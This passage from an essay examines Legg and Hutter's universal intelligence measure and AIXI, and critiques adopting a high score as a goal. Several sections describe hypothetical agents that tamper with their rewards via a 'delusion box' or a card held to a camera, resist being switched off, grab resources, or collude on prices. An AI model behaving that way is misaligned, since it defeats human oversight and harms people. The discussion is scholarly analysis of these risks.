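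The networks could be checked against a known optimum only on simpler data. For sequences in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest networks, including transformers (the type behind most language models) and LSTMs (an older type), matched it on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on the output of random programs also transferred some of their skill to other tasks.

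These results show that ordinary training can produce a near-ideal learner when the possible patterns are simple enough. For the output of random programs, nobody can compute the predictions of Solomonoff's predictor, so we can't tell how close the networks came to it. The proof that training leads to the ideal predictor assumes that the network can represent that predictor and that the training method can find it, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call those assumptions unrealistic.

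Li and Teng (2026) showed in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how a nearly ideal network can go wrong. Suppose its average loss over a whole sequence is 0.01 bits above the minimum. Its extra prediction error, averaged over all environments by their weights, is also tiny. But in a single environment the extra error can reach 0.01 divided by that environment's weight, ignoring constant factors. That is about 10 for an environment with a 10-bit program and about 10,000 for one with a 20-bit program. The ideal predictor's error grows only in proportion to the program's length.

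The proof that errors can get this large uses a predictor that fails only after a rare opening. If that opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, the predictor can guess blindly for the next 10,000 symbols and its average loss will rise by no more than 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, it guesses blindly for those 10,000 symbols in every sequence.

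This is a worst case, and real networks may not fail in this way, but it means that a good average score is weak evidence of good performance in rare environments. Li and Teng also found that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the extra error grows roughly in proportion to C, however rare the environment is. Developers who know that a rare task is important can therefore limit the error on it by adding more examples of it to the training data.

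*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor, a limit that more training cannot remove. This is consistent with Li and Teng's guarantees, which assume that the predictor stays close to the ideal. No program can do that indefinitely for every computable sequence, but a program can get close over sequences of limited length, which may be enough for most engineering purposes.

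### When the score becomes the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now usually simplify this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school judged by exam results, for example, may teach pupils how to pass exams and little else.

Universal intelligence is immune to this in one way, because raising an agent's true score makes it more intelligent by definition. But nobody can compute the true score, so in practice designers would aim at a test, and they could raise the test score without raising the true score much.

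Legg and Veness give the example of a reference machine like the programming language Lisp, which is built around lists. Environments with a list structure would be especially common, so the fastest way to raise an agent's score would be to make it good with lists. Using new random programs for each test stops an agent from memorising the answers, but a designer can still specialise the agent for whatever the language makes common. In the BF version, almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer.

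Legg and Veness also chose the settings that gave each agent its best AIQ score. This was fair to the agents because they all had the same advantage, but the scores are for agents already tuned to the test. The Q-learning program in the anYnt experiment had a similar advantage, which the human participants lacked.

Chollet's ARC puzzles have been a much more popular target. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced that OpenAI's model o3 had solved 75.7 per cent of a set of hidden puzzles within the usual limit on cost. With about 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5 per cent, so a score depends on the computing budget as well as the model.

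The score also leaves out most of Chollet's definition, because the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't account for prior knowledge or experience. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but under Chollet's definition that experience should have counted against the score. ARC Prize said at the time that passing the test did not amount to general intelligence, and it has since moved on to harder tests.

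Because the definition of intelligence is separate from the tests, we can check whether ARC Prize was justified in making them harder. If the new puzzles better measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, ARC Prize has improved the test without changing the definition. If it chose them only because current machines fail them, critics could fairly accuse it of moving the goalposts.

### Did the theory guide the field?

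Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score as a scale with AIXI at the top, which lets them discuss machines beyond the human level without fixing exact thresholds. Although they might be expected to favor the theory, they say that modern AI is arguably not mainly driven by it. They write that deriving practical algorithms from it that work at a large scale "remains elusive", and they compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. They think people may build superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with practice.

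The formal target may have been unnecessary. Like the Wright brothers, the people who built today's systems had rough goals, such as predicting text or winning games, and could see when they were getting closer. The theory had some influence through individuals. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and David Silver, who co-wrote the MC-AIXI paper, later led the company's work on the Go program AlphaGo. But that is weak evidence that the theory shaped the designs. For example, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, but so had earlier Go programs that were not based on AIXI.

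The other reading is that builders have been moving toward universal intelligence without intending to. Language models learn by predicting text, and good prediction is equivalent to compression. A suitable code needs one bit to record a symbol to which the model gave a probability of 1/2, but only about 0.09 bits if the probability was 15/16. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge model on internet text is therefore a limited approximation of universal compression. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding planning to the predictor. They consider it an open question how far today's AI agents do this, and call the whole argument "neither complete nor conclusive".

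But this second reading rules out very little. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that almost any computable way of choosing random programs gives a universal prior for some reference machine, as long as it excludes no program. Many training methods could therefore count as steps towards universal prediction, and even an excellent predictor isn't yet an agent. Internet text also reflects what people chose to write about, so a model trained on it gets good at subjects that interest people. This fits the relevance-weighted measures better than Legg and Hutter's own.

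The first reading fits the history better. MC-AIXI shows that the theory can lead to a working design, but the most capable systems came from other research, and the theory has mostly helped explain them afterwards.

That could change if the theory yielded a useful idea that builders would not otherwise have tried. One candidate, proposed by Grau-Moya and colleagues, is to mix the output of random programs into a language model's training data. Li and Teng give a theoretical reason to expect this could help with tasks that are important but rare in ordinary text. A fair trial would be to train two large models with the same amount of computing, one with the extra data and one without, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks.

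## Whether a high-scoring agent is worth building

Suppose the extra training data helps and the theory eventually leads to a machine that scores far higher than any other. Its builders would have reached their target, but they would still have to decide whether to switch the machine on.

### From the highest score to a good machine

The argument for building the highest-scoring agent might go like this:

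1. This agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score than any other agent we could build.
2. On the weighted average over all computable environments, it would therefore collect more reward than any other.
3. The more reward an agent would collect on that average, the more good it would do.
4. So this is the agent we should build.

Step 2 only restates the definition. Step 3 is a claim about what is good for people, and nothing in the theory supports it. Hutter's theorems about AIXI concern how much reward an agent collects, and they would remain true even if every reward were for something terrible.

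Step 3 holds only under four conditions. The agent's average score has to be a reasonable guide to how well it will do where it is used, which depends on the choice of environments and weights. Whoever controls the rewards has to want something worthwhile. The rewards have to keep matching what that person wants, even when a very capable agent is looking for ways to increase them. And the agent's success must not harm other people more than it benefits its owner. Even then, the highest-scoring agent would only be better than the other agents, and building none of them might be better still.

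### The same ward with the rewards reversed

An environment could simulate a hospital ward where the agent adjusts a patient's pillows, medicine and room temperature, and gets more reward the more comfortable the patient is. The agent can get up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. This environment could have a twin that is the same except that its reward in each round is the maximum minus what the original would have given. If the original would give 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, the twin gives 0.1. The agent does best in the twin by keeping the patient in pain.

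The twin meets Legg and Hutter's conditions on rewards. Its program is the original program plus an instruction to subtract each reward from the round's maximum, which takes the same few bits however long the original program is. The twin therefore can't be much more complex than the original. Reversing the rewards twice restores the original, so the original can't be much more complex than the twin either. If the instruction takes 5 bits, neither environment can have more than 32 times the weight of the other.

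Some environments have no fixed maximum reward for each round, such as a game that gives a reward of 1 in whichever round the agent wins. A twin of that game can spread a total reward of 1 over the rounds and stop giving rewards once the agent wins, so the agent does best by never winning.

So an agent can raise its score by getting better at either comforting patients or hurting them. Legg and Veness's practical test counts the two equally, because it also runs every program with gains and losses swapped. Consider an agent that always comforts the patient, whatever its rewards. If it averages 60 points in the ward, it averages −60 after the swap, so its overall score is 0, the same as an agent that acts at random. An agent that works out which behavior is rewarded, and comforts or hurts the patient accordingly, might average 50 in both runs and score 50 overall.

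A high-scoring agent wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone. In a well-run hospital, the rewards would favour comfort, and the agent would provide it. But most hospitals would prefer a machine that refused to hurt patients whatever the reward, and such a refusal lowers the score under this measure.

### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example, from 2003, is a machine that is superb at planning and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

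Bostrom's machine has a built-in goal, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent always seeks reward, and the environment determines what it is rewarded for. But an engineer could build something like Bostrom's machine by connecting a Legg-Hutter agent to a device that counts paperclips and issues a reward for each one. A device that counted comfortable patients would produce a machine with the same abilities and a different goal. In Legg and Hutter's theory, orthogonality follows almost immediately from separating the agent from its rewards.

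That separation may leave out an important part of intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that intelligence could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. An agent with this ability could question the goals its designers gave it. By that standard, the paperclip machine fails at the most important task, choosing a worthwhile goal. Some philosophers go further and hold that there are moral truths, which a good enough reasoner would discover and act on.

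A defender of Bostrom can accept that "intelligent" includes good judgement about goals. The paperclip machine then isn't intelligent, but it is just as capable and just as dangerous. The defender can use AIXI to answer the claim about moral truths. If AIXI could collect more reward by predicting what the wisest philosophers would conclude, it would learn to predict their conclusions very accurately. But AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would follow those conclusions only when they recommended that action. Anyone who thinks that great reasoning ability always brings good goals has to explain why nobody could build even an approximation of such an agent.

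The orthogonality thesis counters the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it concerns only what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals machines will have. A language model trained on human writing may pick up human concerns along with its skills. The objection is also still useful as a suggestion about what to build. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart ask whether people want completely subservient machines or machines that can help decide what is worth doing. A machine that judged the orders it was given might refuse to hurt the patient, but it might also refuse a reasonable order because its judgement was bad, so it isn't obviously the safer choice.

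### Agents that go after the reward itself

Even if sensible people control the rewards and want only good things, a capable agent may find a way to change its rewards directly, because in a real machine a reward is a number that arrives through a wire or sits in memory. Legg and Hutter could keep rewards out of the agent's control by definition, but a builder has to do it with physical safeguards.

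Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change anything it observes, including its rewards. A reward-seeking agent will set the box to show the maximum reward in every round. A goal-seeking agent that judges its success by what it observes can make the box show the goal already reached. An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly can make the box show the same thing forever. Of the agents they considered, only one that seeks to learn about the world has no use for the box, because it already knows what the box will show.

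Using the box is the intelligent thing to do under Legg and Hutter's definition, because their sum includes environments that contain such boxes, and an agent that uses the box in those environments collects more reward.

A deluded agent can be dangerous because, once it has the maximum reward in every round, it can do better only by making the rounds continue for longer. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. If there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that someone will switch it off, it can expect about 100 more rounds, and reducing that chance to 0.1 per cent raises the number to about 1,000. It therefore has a strong reason to keep people away from the switch, whatever they built it to do.

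In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposed an agent that rates the state of the world according to its own model, instead of rating its observations. If its utility function favors comfortable patients, the agent has no reason to use the box, because its model predicts that the box will change only its observations. But someone still has to specify which part of the model represents a comfortable patient. MIRI ran into the same difficulty when it tried to specify an agent that maximizes the number of diamonds.

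Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a broader argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The reward may be the number on the box, as the agent's makers intend, or whatever number the camera sees. Both explanations fit all the agent's evidence, because the camera has always pointed at the box. The agent can test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

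A simple calculation shows why the agent would try the card. Suppose it earns 0.6 a round, expects 1,000 more rounds and thinks the camera explanation only 10 per cent likely. If that explanation is right, the card will bring an extra 0.4 a round, or 400 in total. The expected gain is about 40, while if the experiment fails, the agent loses at most one round's reward. It would leave the card alone only if it thought the camera explanation less than about 0.15 per cent likely. If the card works, the agent has a reason to keep using more resources to make sure nobody ever takes it away. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne think the consequences would be catastrophic, since people need resources too.

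Their argument rests on six assumptions, which are open to question.

| Assumption | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- |
| The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for what it observes | Many useful systems are not |
| It plans rationally and knows when an experiment is worth the cost | A trained system may only repeat habits that earned reward in training |
| It has no strong bias against the camera explanation | Designers might build in such a bias, or training might produce one |
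| The experiment is cheap | People could watch for tampering and switch off any agent that tries it |
| If theory doesn't rule something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | A machine may have few ways to affect the world |
| An advanced enough agent will probably beat people in a contest for control of the reward, if such a contest is winnable | People may have other capable machines on their side |

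The doubts about planning and bias matter most for the machines people build now. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which need not include any thought of the reward. A machine trained to comfort patients might come to care about their comfort, or about something else, without wanting a high reward. This is a good reason not to assume that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument applies to every trained system.

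It is less help to someone who has adopted the Legg-Hutter score as a target. AIXI is built to consider every computable explanation and to plan for reward, and the more closely designers imitate it, the more their agent will do both. Its only bias among explanations is toward shorter programs. For AIXI to leave the card alone in the example, the program for the camera explanation would have to be about ten bits longer than the program for the intended one, and it might well be shorter. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne mention designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that imitate people or look only a short way ahead, but these give up some of the planning that makes AIXI's score so high.

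### Machines that don't know what we want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the usual definition of intelligence is at fault. In what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People have to give such a machine its objectives, and they are bad at writing them down. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards. A robot that was more intelligent in this sense would be better at stopping them.

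Russell would instead aim for machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives. Achieving them would be the machine's only goal, but it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do.

Assistance games express this idea mathematically. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a robot act together and share a payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. Unlike Legg and Hutter's agents, the robot doesn't receive the payoff as a signal, so it has to work out what the person wants.

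In an example from Russell's book, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to her and a staple 48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04. But if she does that with the robot watching, it will conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, she gives up 4 cents, but the robot learns that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.

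The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it is considering booking a holiday for Harriet, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the holiday is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Booking without asking is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot waits and Harriet switches it off whenever the holiday is a bad idea, the average is 6. Waiting is still the best choice if she is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time.

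This reason to defer weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that she would like the holiday, it will wait only if it expects her to be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky objects that once a robot has learned all it can from people, it has no more reason to defer to them, even if a design flaw has led it to the wrong conclusion. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add that approximate versions of these robots could fail much as reward-seekers do, by interfering with the data they learn from.

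An assistance game still has a clear advantage over the Legg-Hutter score as a target. A robot gets no credit for being equally good at hurting the patient, because the only payoff is the person's. But that payoff depends on "our objectives", which are hard to define.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that Occam's razor isn't enough to infer what an irrational person wants. Someone who wants comfort and pursues it well behaves exactly like someone who wants pain and always chooses the worst way to get it. The second explanation takes only a few more bits to describe, as the ward with reversed rewards did. People know which explanation fits most patients, but the robot needs a source for that knowledge besides behaviour and simplicity.

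People also want different things, and their wishes change. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a system that satisfies people's preferences also shapes those preferences. They cite a study that found YouTube users moving from milder to more extreme content, some of it reachable through the site's recommendations. A machine could do well at satisfying our objectives by first making those objectives easier to satisfy.

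Much of the difficulty in Russell's proposal is therefore in deciding whom "our" refers to and how to combine the payoffs of people who disagree. Until somebody decides, an assistance game is an incomplete target. It is still an improvement on the Legg-Hutter score, because a team that builds an assistance game has to write these decisions down, while a team that aims for the score can do much of its work without noticing the question.

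### One goal for a whole field

Other critics object to seeking a single goal at all. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should pursue many specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. They give universal intelligence as an example of a definition that presents a question about values as a purely technical one.

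Legg and Hutter want a test or definition of intelligence that favours no culture or species and doesn't depend on human judges' opinions. They acknowledge that debates about human intelligence are heated because they affect how people value one another, but consider the debate about machine intelligence less politically charged.

Although the formula treats all goals alike apart from their complexity, a machine that will pursue any goal is most useful to whoever controls its rewards. A few companies would probably have that control, because training the largest models is so expensive. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that few people outside the two companies would have chosen.

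*Unsocial Intelligence* gives a reason to expect any definition of intelligence to involve value judgements. Calling something intelligent both describes and praises it, as calling it healthy does, so deciding what counts as intelligent is partly deciding what is desirable. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object that most definitions of AGI come from people with a lot of influence over the technology, and few from the people it is most likely to harm. They think experts need to do more than publish their reasoning, because most readers lack the knowledge to see what alternatives to a technical choice they could argue for. They compare this with climate science, where developed countries submitted 89 per cent of the government reviews of one summary for policymakers.

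Leaving people out of decisions can also make the results worse. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart describe community groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had housework to do. The study they cite found that this made the groups both less effective and less fair. For AI they suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, though they expect experts to remain indispensable.

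The case against AGI as a goal applies only partly to universal intelligence. Much of that case is that people don't agree on what AGI means, but the formula for universal intelligence has a definite meaning once people agree on a reference machine. The criticism about values does apply, because a project that adopts the formula as its target also adopts the weights it gives to different environments, which no assembly chose.

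The criticism also concerns the whole field more than any one project. Even if a field has many goals, each project in it needs one, and some of those goals could be mathematical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, and that unifying the field conflicts with having many goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. Few people would object to that goal, but those who accept it could still disagree about whether to build a particular machine.

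### Worlds that respond

A machine can do exactly what its owner wants and still leave people worse off. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three booking systems competing for restaurant tables in San Francisco in 2027. The systems learn to make phantom reservations, the restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. Researchers have also found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication, so that each collects plenty of reward at customers' expense.

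Trivedi and colleagues call an approach to AI solipsistic if it treats the world as unresponsive. Developers who take this approach assume that the environment doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, that it will be the same in use as in training, and that other agents are only things to predict. Trivedi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter as a source of these assumptions.

Trivedi and colleagues mainly worry that an agent that exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour gives those people a reason to change. Suppose a booking system finds tables for 90 out of 100 users when its makers test it on last year's records, but for only 60 after restaurants adapt. Further training on the old records might raise the test score but leave even fewer users with tables after restaurants adapt. Trivedi and colleagues give conditions under which this happens. One is that other people's responses hurt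 the system, so the result doesn't cover helpful responses, such as pedestrians learning to read a self-driving car's signals.

Genewein and colleagues reply that maximising the Legg-Hutter score would not, in principle, lead to a solipsistic superintelligence, because the score already covers changing environments and cooperative tasks. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers, so the two camps overlap.

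As Genewein and colleagues say, the formula covers environments that include other agents, even restaurants that start overbooking after too many reservations go unused. But it gives little weight to environments where those agents are capable. For every cooperative task, the set also contains a matching task that rewards the agent for sabotaging the cooperation. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can cooperate when it is rewarded for doing so, but the same agent may not cooperate when it isn't.

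Trivedi and colleagues also argue that dealing with other agents is more than a harder prediction problem. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when news that one candidate is winning makes the other's supporters more likely to vote. Large-scale use of a new machine also creates situations that no past data can describe. Both problems limit prediction, but a machine designed for cooperation would face them too.

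Their argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. They think people in an open society accept important decisions partly because they can contest them, so a perfect forecast would not entitle a machine to decide for everyone. If a system correctly predicted where each person would most enjoy dinner and assigned the tables, some people would still resent having no say. A programmer could write an environment that rewards the agent for consulting people first. But somebody would have to choose that environment, because the formula gives nearly as much weight to an otherwise identical one that rewards the agent for ignoring them.

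In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues accept that avoiding solipsistic superintelligence is an important practical problem. They expect a highly cooperative machine to require more careful training and evaluation than today's mostly static tests provide. Trivedi and colleagues propose tests in which the other participants adapt to the system. The testers would have to decide who those participants are and how they learn, and different choices could favour different machines.

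### Whether a yardstick recommends anything

Those who define intelligence can reply to most of these criticisms that measuring how well agents achieve goals doesn't imply that anyone should build the highest-scoring agent, just as measuring height doesn't imply that anyone should be tall. Genewein and colleagues say something similar when they describe their use of the score as "not literal".

The reply works if the score is treated only as a measure of ability. An agent that can either comfort or hurt the patient has more abilities than one that can only comfort, and a measure of ability should reflect that. Giving the first agent a higher score doesn't imply that anyone should build it.

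But Legg and Hutter also presented the definition as a target, and Hutter had designed AIXI before the measure existed. Someone who proposes building an agent can't answer whether it is worth building by saying that a measure is neutral.

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They discuss possible routes from AGI to superintelligence and what might slow progress, but they don't say that anyone should take those routes. Still, a scale can influence people without an explicit recommendation. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart give the example of the levels of driving automation, which an engineering society introduced to simplify communication. Critics argue that the levels promoted a single vision of future transport, centred on automated cars. A scale that runs from AGI to AIXI could have a similar effect on AI research, although there is little evidence that it has.

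Genewein and colleagues also consider a machine so capable that even a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They call it an oversight to think that people would then be obsolete. In their view, people would still have to use the machine to produce things that people find "useful and worthwhile".
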